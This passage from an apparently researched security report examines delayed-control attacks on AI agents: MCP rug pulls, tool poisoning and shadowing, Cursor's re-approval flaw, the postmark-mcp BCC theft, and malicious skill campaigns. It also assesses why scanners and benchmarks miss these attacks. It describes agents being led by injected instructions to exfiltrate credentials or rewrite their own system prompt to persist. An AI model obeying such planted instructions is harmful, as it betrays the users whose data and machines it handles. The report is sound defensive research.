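A server can also change a tool's annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that a client might approve a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically, but ask the user to confirm a destructive one. Clients must distrust annotations from servers they don't trust, but this rule gives little protection when a trusted server turns hostile. If its operator relabels a destructive tool as read-only, a client that approves read-only tools automatically may stop asking the user to confirm that tool's actions.

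### Description, code and results

The developer's plugin came with an MCP server for document storage. Suppose the server has a tool for saving files. The operator could rewrite the tool's description to instruct the model to attach other files as well. The operator could also leave the description alone and change the code to send a copy of each saved document to a second address. Or the operator could change what the tool returns, for example by inserting an instruction to the model into a title in a list of documents.

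| What changes | What the client can see on a local server | What the client can see on a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| The description | The full new text, when it next requests the list | The same |
| The code behind an unchanged description | Nothing in the protocol's messages, though other software can inspect the files on disk | Nothing |
| The results | Each result as it arrives, with no approved version to compare it with | The same |

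The description is the easiest of these to check because the client receives all of it and could keep a copy, or a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), to compare with later versions.

A remote server's operator can replace its code between two calls, and the user's computer holds nothing to inspect. A local server's files are on the user's computer, so a package manager or security program can at least identify the version. In a Hacker News discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs said that he expected package managers to vet local servers and that remote ones are harder to verify. However, checking local files achieves little if the local server is a thin program that passes every request to a remote service.

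Results are visible, but they are supposed to vary, so nobody can approve next month's search results in advance. A tool can declare an output schema, which describes the form of its results, and the specification recommends that clients check results against it. This keeps instructions out of a field that accepts only numbers, such as a temperature, but not out of a field that accepts free text, such as a document's title.

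*I built a security scanner that attacks you* describes a developer's test of some of these differences using a home-made server called CodeGuard. The server looked for leaked passwords and vulnerable libraries, and had a switch for turning on hostile behaviour. The developer connected it to the clients Claude Desktop, Cursor and Cline. After three normal uses of CodeGuard's reporting tool, the server changed the tool's description to request the contents of a private file. Claude Desktop and Cursor warned the user. Cline displayed the changed description without a warning, but its model did not follow the instruction. None of the clients showed the user what had changed or required a new approval. The developer attributes the two warnings to the models detecting that the text was suspicious.

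The result was worse when the harmful behaviour was in the code. Another CodeGuard tool read files and sent part of their contents to an outside address. When the developer told each agent to use that tool, all three clients ran it and none showed any sign of the transfer.

One person tested one server, and the write-up doesn't give the number of repeated trials, so the models' refusals are weak evidence that they would refuse again. The finding about code is stronger, because the transfer took place inside the tool and neither the model nor the client received any message about it.

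### Where the term "rug pull" came from

The term "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency, where it describes promoters who attract investors to a project and then disappear with the money. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) applied it to tool servers, defining an MCP rug pull as a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. Invariant compared this with package indexes, where a publisher can add harmful code to a package that people already use.

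The same note described tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions, and shadowing, in which one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tools. A rug pull that uses shadowing can be very hard to notice. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, so the hostile tool never has to run. The log can list only calls to trusted tools, with the harm hidden in the values the model passed to them.

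A few days later, the developer Elena Cross called the idea "silent redefinition" in *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, describing a tool that looks safe on the first day and is diverting the user's secret keys by the seventh. Willison quoted her on 9 April, and the term is sometimes traced to her post. Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote Invariant's note, pointed out in the Hacker News discussion that she was citing attacks his company had described first, and the dates support him.

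Willison also reported a demonstration by Invariant that used a genuine WhatsApp server alongside a malicious one. The malicious server first offered a harmless fact-of-the-day tool, then changed the tool's description to one that had the agent send the user's message history to a stranger through the genuine server's tools. Willison was pessimistic about prompt injection in general, but he thought rug pulls "can at least be prevented" if clients show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change.

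Both early sources had something to promote. Cross's post ends with her idea for a scanning product, and Invariant Labs launched its own scanner in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), ten days after its note. But the specification allows definitions to change, so the mechanism can be confirmed without relying on either source.

### The missing re-approval in Cursor

In July 2025, the security company Check Point found that Cursor asked the user for approval once and then applied that approval to things the user had never seen. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

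A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with each server's name, the command that starts it on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor showed an approval prompt the first time an entry appeared and from then on identified the entry only by its name. Someone with permission to edit a shared code repository could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a hostile one under the same name. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers demonstrated this by getting lasting remote access to a test victim's machine.

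According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, and an attacker who could already write files on the victim's computer could also exploit it. Check Point reported the problem on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, so Charikov and his colleagues tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a prompt, and the changed server could not start until the user accepted the change.

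The fix ties approval to the contents of the configuration entry, but it covers less than the advisory's title might suggest. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records the title as "Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals". A server definition here is the line in a file that starts the server. It doesn't include the tool definitions that the server sends once it is running. The operator of a remote server can therefore rewrite every tool without changing the server's address in the configuration file. Similarly, if an entry tells the computer to run the latest version of a package, the entry stays the same when the publisher releases a malicious version.

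### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, a publisher released a malicious version of postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi found that the developer had copied code from Postmark's genuine repository and published it on npm under the same name. Koi says versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly.

Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email. Koi says nothing else changed. The recipient couldn't see the extra address, and the agent had no sign of a problem because each email went out as requested. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

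Koi estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called the figure a guess. It assumed that 20% of the tool's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, treated these as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool. Koi did not count actual stolen emails or name any affected organisation.

The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads of the package, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week. This hardly changes Koi's calculation, which used only one week of downloads, because 20% of 1,643 is still about 330. The weaker steps are the guesses about active use and daily emails, and the assumption that each download represents a separate organisation. Downloads of earlier versions also count only if those users later updated to 1.0.16.

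The total does cast doubt on Koi's account of a tool that had earned trust over months. So does *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT). It says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean period lasted about two days. Koi also sells a monitoring product, and the story advertises that product better if the tool had long been trusted before it turned malicious.

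Whether postmark-mcp was a rug pull depends on the definition. It wasn't one under Invariant's original definition, because the code changed but, by Koi's account, the tool's description did not. Someone can therefore accept Koi's technical account and still say that nobody has confirmed a rug pull in the wild. Under the broader definition, which covers any change that makes an approved package malicious, it was a rug pull for people who installed a clean version and then updated, but not for anyone who first installed version 1.0.16, which was already malicious.

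The broader sense is more useful to a defender. A client that compared tool descriptions and warned the user of every change would have stopped Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration if the user heeded the warning, but it would have missed postmark-mcp.

### Are skills safer because they are files?

Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, compared skills with MCP servers in its spring 2026 report *Lethal by Design*. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026), Noma found that most widely used skills had at least one risky characteristic and that most MCP servers deployed in organisations had high-risk capabilities. But Noma thought skills were more resistant to rug pulls, because a skill is usually a static file that someone has to update by hand. A server configured with `@latest` instead of a version number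 fetches any new release each time the agent loads it.

In the postmark-mcp case, a user whose configuration specified the latest version would have received the BCC line the next time the server loaded. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code in place.

The point about skills holds only for a skill that contains everything it needs. AIR's and Moltbook's skills both took instructions from live pages, and automatic plugin updates can replace a skill's own files. A local MCP server with a fixed version, fixed libraries and no need to contact the internet is at least as resistant to silent change as any skill. Noma's contrast is between fixed content and content that someone else can replace, and skills and MCP servers can contain either kind.

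Noma also considers skills harder to observe. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) summarises its argument that servers behave deterministically, while skills act through the model's reasoning and leave almost no forensic trail. A server's behaviour can still change overnight if its operator replaces the code, but the point about skills is important for live pages. A client can identify a tool description because it arrives in response to `tools/list`, so it could compare the description with the version the user approved. When a skill sends the agent to a web page, the text arrives through an ordinary web request. The client has no approved copy of that page, and it cannot tell from the request whether the agent will obey the page or only read it.

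## How common is the exposure, and has it been used in real attacks?

About half of public skills refer to something outside their own files. Researchers have confirmed that far fewer are malicious, and most known campaigns used skills that were malicious when published. But in at least one campaign, on skills.sh, attackers published harmless copies of existing skills, waited for installs to build up, and then added instructions to steal credentials.

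Surveys of agent packages report rates from 0.16% to 52% because they measure different things. The broadest surveys count packages that refer to any outside content, including a skill that links to Google's genuine documentation. Narrower surveys count packages that refer to untrusted outside content, such as a skill that links to an expired domain, even if nobody has misused the link. Only counts of packages shown to be malicious measure attacks.

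### References to outside content

PromptArmor analysed 1,046,413 distinct skills and found an external package or web address in 545,555 of them (52.1%). Of these, 522,456 referred to a web address and 133,074 imported a package, so roughly 110,000 did both.

| Where the address leads | Skills |
|---|---|
| Code hosting, such as GitHub | 305,044 |
| Miscellaneous third-party sites | 244,399 |
| Skill marketplaces | 141,091 |
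| Documentation and reference sites | 82,084 |
| Placeholder or example addresses | 65,269 |
| Cloud services | 49,075 |
| Social and communication sites | 25,465 |
| Outside AI companies | 23,343 |
| Package registries | 17,464 |
| Local or numeric addresses | 12,206 |
| File-delivery networks | 3,968 |

The rows add up to far more than 522,456 because one skill can contain several kinds of address.

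PromptArmor says all these skills reach an external source, but a count of references can't establish that. A placeholder address leads nowhere useful, and a local one may point to the user's own computer. An agent might never open a link to the author's home page, which may be there for human readers. A GitHub link can be safe from later changes if it points to one exact revision of a file, but the breakdown doesn't separate fixed links from changeable ones.

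Nearly all the package imports came from the main Python and JavaScript registries, but here too the analysis doesn't show how many skills pinned a specific version.

The 52.1% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of skills that could have a delayed control channel. The true share could be higher, since a skill can send an agent to "the latest documentation" without giving an address. PromptArmor lists later changes to a package or web page among the risks, but it didn't measure how often the content changed. The figure covers only skills, not MCP servers.

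### Content in untrusted hands

AIR also published a narrower figure: 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about one in eight, relied on outside content that it considered untrusted. That result depends on the signals AIR chose and how it weighted them. Whether a source is trustworthy also depends on who is using it and who owns it. A company's internal page may be a sensible source for its own staff but unknown to everyone else. A site that deserves trust today can also change owners later, as Moltbook did.

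A dead link is easier to judge because users have no reason to trust whoever claims the address next. AIR, which called this problem SkillJacking, found 925 live skills that drew libraries or instructions from dead links.

Accounts of SkillJacking differ on whether attackers had already taken over those links. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR registered the links itself, which gave it control of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. On that account, SkillJacking was a demonstration by researchers, and the 925 skills are not evidence of a criminal campaign. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so it has good access to the company but is not an independent source. AIR also released a skill scanner on the day it published the research.

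The 134,000 figure needs the same caution as the 26,000 in AIR's landing-page test. That is about 145 agents per skill, which is plausible, but Sequoia Capital doesn't explain how AIR counted the agents. Some users may have installed a skill and never run it again, so AIR may have been able to direct far fewer agents.

The 925 skills matter even if the agent count is wrong, because a stranger could have added instructions to them by buying a domain name or opening a free account.

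### Skills shown to be malicious

A scanner can flag a skill as dangerous when its author was only careless. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed 81.1% of the findings it classified to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation errors were the most common kind of oversight. These are shares of findings, so they don't mean that 18.9% of skills were malicious. The group also identified 2,490 skills, 5.0% of the registry, with multi-stage attack chains.

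*Agent Skills in the Wild* had also found risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, but it did not establish which skills were meant to do harm. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberately malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

First, they searched the instructions and scripts for 14 patterns seen in known attacks, using a language model to help search the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate three to five times with different inputs, in an isolated container planted with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Finally, two researchers independently examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the original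 collection. The registries later removed all 157.

Remote script execution, in which a skill downloads code from elsewhere and runs it, appeared in 118 of the 157 skills (75%). The paper's 25.2% figure for this technique is its share of the 632 flaws the team labelled, and a single skill could have several.

One publisher accounts for much of the 75%. It produced 85 of the malicious skills from a single template. Each imitated a different brand and included an assurance that users' credentials were safe, while installing code from an outside server. At least 83 of the 85 used remote script execution, compared with a little under half of the other 72 malicious skills.

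Whoever hosts a downloaded script can change the attack later, and Liu and colleagues suggest that attackers value this flexibility. But the team didn't track the downloads over several months to see whether the scripts changed. The 118 skills show that attackers often keep code outside the package, but they don't show whether attackers waited for approval before making that code harmful.

Some of the confirmed skills gave an attacker continuing control in other ways. A calculator skill contained a reverse shell, a program that connects out to an attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. A presentation skill opened one every 30 seconds. Another skill redirected every request meant for Claude to an attacker's server, which substituted a different model. The attacker could read everything the user sent and could presumably shape the replies. Two more stayed inactive until they received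 a codeword. All of these skills contained the malicious part at publication, though the attacker's orders could arrive much later.

The count of 157 is a minimum. The team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and these could easily have included a skill whose only problem was an ordinary-looking documentation link. The container also stopped each run after 60 seconds. When the researchers examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the rest were similar, the study missed around 80 malicious skills among its candidates.

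A much larger group, 93.2% of the 413, contained what the team calls dormant triggers, which didn't activate during the test. The team didn't show that these triggers would have done harm. If a modest share would have, the true total would be several times 157.

### Why the malicious share varies so much

Other surveys found malicious content far more often. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, close to 2% if each came from a separate skill. It checked the skills against eight policies, drawn from a manual review of several hundred skills, using both fixed rules and language models as judges. It also found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills, but these issues need not be malicious.

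Koi's audit of ClawHub in January 2026 produced an even higher figure. The news site gentic.news, a second-hand source, reports that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, almost 12%, and that 335 of them belonged to one coordinated campaign. Without that campaign, the audit would have found six in about 2,500, or 0.24%, not far from the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found on other sites.

One busy attacker can therefore multiply a marketplace's malicious share within weeks, much as the brand-imitating publisher more than doubled the number of malicious skills on SkillsMP and skills.rest. A rate from one site in one month is a poor estimate of the chance that a particular skill is malicious, because a well-known team's skill and an anonymous upload from last week carry very different risks.

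The way researchers collect skills also affects how common malicious ones appear. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) examined 35,878 skills submitted to the malware-analysis service. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, so the share of malicious skills in this collection would probably overstate their share of a marketplace. The collection is still useful for studying how attackers hide instructions.

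### Campaigns that were malicious from the start

The ClawHavoc campaign placed more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace, and appears to be the campaign that dominated Koi's audit. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026), the skills' instruction files listed downloading and running a program as a routine setup step for the agent. The program was an information stealer that searched for browser passwords, the contents of the system's password store, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and cryptocurrency wallets.

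ClawHavoc kept its payload outside the package, as a delayed attack would, but the skill was malicious from the start because the published version already contained the instruction to fetch the payload. A reviewer who followed the setup step and examined the program could have caught the attack before anyone installed the skill. In AIR's landing-page test, the same check would have led to genuine Google documentation until AIR replaced the page.

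The Next Web describes real campaigns as having used AIR's trick for months, by keeping the submitted skill clean and hosting the payload on a site that the agent visits at install time. A scanner that reads only the submitted files would miss the harmful part in both cases, but the timing differs. Unlike AIR's method, an attack whose payload is ready at installation doesn't require users to keep the skill or the agent to return to the page.

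PromptArmor found a family of 76 skills that used a similar method. Each listed a supposedly required helper program, and directed Windows users to a password-protected archive on GitHub and Mac users to a text-sharing page for a command to run. The operators could have changed that page at any time, which would have allowed a delayed attack. PromptArmor describes the family as malicious but doesn't report an earlier, harmless version.

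Some attackers used fake packages instead of working ones. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers and delivered SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware. This wave peaked in April 2026, and its packages appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, also reports over 14 million downloads, but that total covers a wider operation of about 7,600 repositories, most of which had nothing to do with agent packages. The total therefore can't show how many agents were affected.

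Attackers can also put malicious material behind a link that a scanner doesn't follow. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports such a case in the official MCP Registry, a public directory of tool servers, during an outbreak of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages. The entry described a cryptocurrency security tool and linked to a clean Python package and a GitHub repository that contained malicious content. OX says the clean package was there to get past automated scanners. The attack required no change after approval, provided that the check covered only the package.

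### The skills that turned malicious later

Zenity Labs, a research group at a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed the clearest delayed campaign in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh and published them under names easily mistaken for the originals. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had gained a good number of installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and access tokens for code repositories, and send them out with details of the computer.

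One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times. That total doesn't show how many people installed them, and Zenity could not say how many people the campaign harmed.

The number of malicious copies could be far lower than the 1.7 million installs, because the press accounts don't separate installs made before the attackers changed the skills from those made after. AIR had changed only a page behind a link, but these attackers changed the skills themselves, so a user who already had a harmless copy would normally keep it until they updated or reinstalled the skill. Anyone who first installed a skill after the change got the malicious version immediately. The early installs may have helped the attackers mainly by making the skills look popular to later users.

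Like the postmark-mcp case, this still counts as a rug pull in the broad sense, at least for early users who later updated. But in the campaigns described here, no criminals are documented rewriting a linked page while the skill's files stayed the same. Only AIR did that, in its own demonstration. A marketplace that kept the old versions of the skills.sh copies could have found the added instructions by comparing them with the new versions, but that comparison would not have caught AIR's change to the linked page.

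Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, one contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the skill would be reinstalled if the user deleted it. Another secretly replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with an imitation. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Users still had to remove any malicious copies they already had.

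The researchers also found hundreds of empty package names, which Zenity believes attackers had reserved for future use. An empty package would pass any review of its contents. If Zenity is right, the attackers were preparing to repeat the method on a larger scale.

### Are most malicious packages bad from the first version?

OX Security's *Plug and Pray* report seems to suggest that delayed attacks are the exception. Between July and October 2026, the company examined 542,207 software components from npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", which left no clean version to compare them with.

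The 82% figure probably means that 82% of the MCP servers OX judged malicious were already malicious when OX first saw them. It isn't clear what the figure is a share of, but it comes straight after two others about MCP servers, so it probably describes servers and not all four kinds of component. It can't be a share of all MCP servers, because the article elsewhere separates flagged servers from the rest. Applying the same percentage to skills would be a guess.

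Of the skills flagged in the survey, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. None ran code during installation, compared with 16% of flagged MCP servers that ran code when installed or imported. A skill's harmful code usually runs later, when the agent follows the skill's instructions, which is why Snyk treats a skill's setup steps as the counterpart of other packages' post-install scripts. The survey's result is therefore compatible with the study by Liu and colleagues, in which 75% of malicious skills used remote script execution.

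A survey that began in July would record a server as malicious from its "first observed" version, even if the server had been harmless for six months before turning malicious in June. Similarly, a server that turned malicious in December would count as harmless in a survey that ended in October. OX observed packages for only four months, so it had a limited chance to see them change.

Researchers' detection methods are probably also better at finding packages that are malicious from the start. Many scanners examine a package when it is published or installed, so they can miss a harmless skill whose linked page changes later. Remote servers are even harder to check. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where outsiders could not verify the code.

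A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be the true share of malicious packages that were bad from the start, and let *r* be the chance of finding a delayed one divided by the chance of finding an early one. The share that researchers would observe is then

*e* / (*e* + *r*(1 − *e*))

If both kinds of attack are equally easy to find, *r* is 1, and an observed share of 82% for early attacks is also the true share. If researchers are half as likely to find a delayed attack, the true share falls to about 70%. If they are a fifth as likely, it falls to 48%, which makes delayed attacks slightly more common. Nobody has measured *r*, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

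There are also reasons to think that packages that are malicious from the start really are more common. ClawHavoc's operators got hundreds of openly malicious skills onto a marketplace. A delayed attack takes more time and resources, and it can fail if users lose interest before the change. Attackers have little reason to delay while the quick method works, though better checks at publication would give them one.

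## Why do checks at installation miss it?

A check at installation examines a package before the harmful text exists. Better scanners find more of what is already in the package, and some run it to see what it does, but none can read what the owner of a web page will add to it later. A scanner can at most warn that the package fetches instructions from a page that can change.

### What each kind of scanner reads

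The simplest scanners search a package's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast, and a user can see which rule matched. They do badly with ordinary English because it can describe the same action in many ways. Many marketplaces use VirusTotal, which passes files to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that rate web addresses.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that translates each written instruction into a line of a simple program and joins the result to the package's real code, so that program analysis can follow data through both. In the paper's example, the instructions in a skill for editing presentations had the agent run a backup script after every edit, and the script sent the file to an outside server. A backup step looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files,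 so the problem shows only when someone traces the user's presentation from the instruction, through the script, to the outside server.

Other scanners give the package's text to a language model and ask whether it is malicious. The model can compare what a skill does with its intended purpose. But *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that prompt injection or a harmless-sounding description in the package can mislead the model.

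A sandbox scanner runs the package in an isolated environment and records what happens. According to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), Permiso Security's SandyClaw, a commercial example, logs the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables. Such a scanner can only record what the agent does during that run.

| Kind of scanner | Input | What it can learn about a linked page |
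|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | The package's files | The address |
| Program analysis | The operations in the instructions and code | The address, and what the package does with the download |
| Language model as reader | The text of the files | The address, and the stated reason for visiting it |
| Execution in a sandbox | The actions of an agent using the package | The page as it stood during the run, if the agent opened it |

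Many products combine these methods. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine skill scanners. Five used no language model, three combined one with fixed rules, and one relied on a language model alone. All nine skipped some of a package's files or folders.

### Two ways to miss a linked page

In the earlier model, *p* is the installed package and *c*(*t*) is the content it fetches at time *t*. A scanner that never opens the link checks only *p*, so it could miss ClawHavoc's malicious program even though the program was already online. A scanner can avoid this failure by following the link and examining *c*(0).

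In the other failure, the scanner opens the link, reads *c*(0) and correctly finds it harmless, but the owner later publishes something else. In AIR's landing-page test, *c*(0) was Google's genuine documentation, so a more thorough scan would only have strengthened the clean verdict. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its scanner follows links and still offer no protection against a later change.

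Sometimes the scanned package isn't the one the user installs. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh does not distribute its own copies of skills. The installer downloads them from GitHub, so the files can change between the scan and the download. The researchers found 121 skills, listed on skills.sh and another marketplace, that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. The most downloaded had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the account names themselves to keep attackers out. If an attacker had claimed one first, an old clean scan would no longer have applied to the files users were downloading.

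### How often scanners disagree

Scanners also give conflicting results on whether a package already contains malicious content. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one, 1,629 by two, 540 by three and 168 by four. All five scanners flagged 33 skills, or 0.12% of the total.

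One reason is that scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of these, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner and 468 by all three. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 7%. Among skills that ClawHub judged only suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power or don't disclose what it will do.

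These percentages don't show which scanner is more accurate. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, and several NVIDIA employees co-wrote the study.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured three scanners against human judgement. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the other two caught 25% and 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

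In that last figure, a flag from the reviewers meant only that someone should take a closer look, not that the skill was malicious. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned versions, so the rates may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

One clean result is weak evidence that a package is safe today. Running more scanners at installation can strengthen that evidence, but it can't catch later changes to a page the package fetches. Every scanner AIR ran on its skill passed it, so comparing the results would not have revealed a problem. According to The Next Web, Trail of Bits tested several scanners in 2026 and concluded that an attacker can keep revising a malicious package until it passes.

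### Running the skill first

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SkillDetonate, a sandbox scanner that assesses a skill by its effects. It gives the skill to a working agent and records programs' requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server.

SkillDetonate also controls which files the agent can see. The agent gets the real contents of the skill's own files, but if it opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, it gets a unique marker in place of the secret. SkillDetonate then tracks the marker by treating everything a program writes after reading marked data as marked too, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide its origin. The language model also receives only the marker, so if the marker appears in the model's output, the data came from that file.

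Sending marked data to a server that isn't on an approved list raises an alarm. So does writing outside the permitted folders, or running a program from an untrusted source.

A skill can also write itself new instructions while it runs. When a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate feeds it back into the same session, and the agent acts on it as if it had come with the package. With this feedback switched off, detection of skills that kept their real instructions hidden until they ran fell from 95% to 30%. With the feedback on but the markers removed, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because a skill that only opens a sensitive file then looks the same as one that steals it.

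With both features on, SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, with about 2% false positives. These averages include disguised versions of the same skills, and disguising them barely changed SkillDetonate's detection rate. Cisco's scanner caught 99% of the real skills in their original form but about 10% of the disguised ones.

The results are strong, though the tests were easier than a real marketplace would be. The 87% figure covers only 622 of the 703 real skills the team started with, because the team left out those whose harm it couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. The 2% false alarm rate comes from three false alarms in 150 runs of harmless skills, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Each skill took about two and a half minutes to check, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner.

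Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained an instruction that the agent read but didn't carry out. Others needed an account or a server that was no longer available. If a server is offline during the check, the sandbox has nothing to observe, but the attacker could bring the server back later.

### Why a perfect run would still miss it

SkillDetonate tests a skill with *c*(0), the content available on the day of the run. That would still be true if it made the agent follow every instruction, recorded every action and judged each one correctly.

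On the day AIR submitted its skill, this scanner would have detected the agent setting up Google's software. It might have flagged the installation, depending on which sources its operator had approved, but it couldn't have caught the instruction to run AIR's script, which wasn't on the page yet. Feeding new instructions back into the session wouldn't have helped, because that covers only instructions that appear during the run.

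Ji and colleagues define skill malware as a package whose own contents produce the harmful behaviour. This excludes a skill that becomes harmful when an outside page changes, so their detection rates, including the 87%, don't apply to delayed control channels.

### What the benchmarks measure

A scanner's published score usually comes from a benchmark, a collection of packages that researchers have labelled malicious or harmless. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources, generated 3,214, and took the other 27 from material for testing tools.

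The generated skills fill a gap, because 86% of the collected ones used the same kind of attack, a fake software requirement that the agent would install. VirusTotal's detection rate varied by up to 66 percentage points between parts of the benchmark, enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The strongest tool made for skills caught 98% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. That matters here because a delayed channel can consist entirely of written instructions.

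Even so, the benchmark doesn't test for fetched instructions that turn malicious after installation. Guo and colleagues define a skill as a pair, (*M*, *C*), where *M* is the instruction file and *C* is the set of scripts. These make up the package *p*, but the definition has no term for *c*(*t*), the content fetched at time *t*. Some of the benchmark's attacks do have the agent fetch something and run it. But a generated skill is included only if it causes harm during a test run, so whatever it fetches must already be malicious. AIR's skill would not have qualified until AIR changed the page it fetched.

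Newer detectors have the same limit. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a detector that uses small language models, which a company can run on its own computers without sending private code to an outside service. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.905 out of 1 on MalSkillBench and 0.807 on a harder set of confirmed real-world malicious skills. Ou and colleagues assume that the defender has the complete package before it runs, and they exclude behaviour that appears only at runtime. But when a skill follows a live page, nobody has its complete instructions in advance.

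A benchmark for skills that fetch instructions after installation would have to test each skill twice. In the first test, the linked page would be harmless, so a scanner would score a point for reporting that the skill depends on the page, since calling the skill malicious would be wrong. In the second, the page would be hostile, and the benchmark would measure whether any other defence stopped the agent from following it.

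### What a scan can still do

Scanning at installation is still worthwhile, because most known malicious packages were already malicious when published. Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Zhao and colleagues used their scanner, test runs and manual checks to confirm 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub. Removing these skills before anyone installed them would have spared users real harm.

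A scan can also report a changeable link as a risk in itself. In March 2026, Snyk's *awesome-ai-security-overview* (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that maintains a list of AI security resources. Snyk reported nothing malicious but warned, as with the version-checking skill described earlier, that the agent reads a public file whose contents could influence the agent's actions.

This kind of warning avoids the timing problem because it describes *p*. The instruction to fetch the file is in the package, so a scanner can find it on the first day. The warning stays accurate as long as the instruction is there, even if the file changes.

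Sandbox scanners can find addresses that never appear in the package's text, because they log the agent's network requests. If a skill tells the agent to look up "the latest documentation" without giving a link, a search for links finds nothing, but the log shows which site the agent visited. The agent might choose a different site on another day, so the log can't list every possible source.

Scanners don't apply the idea consistently, though. Snyk's gave AIR's skill no such warning.

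### The cost in false alarms

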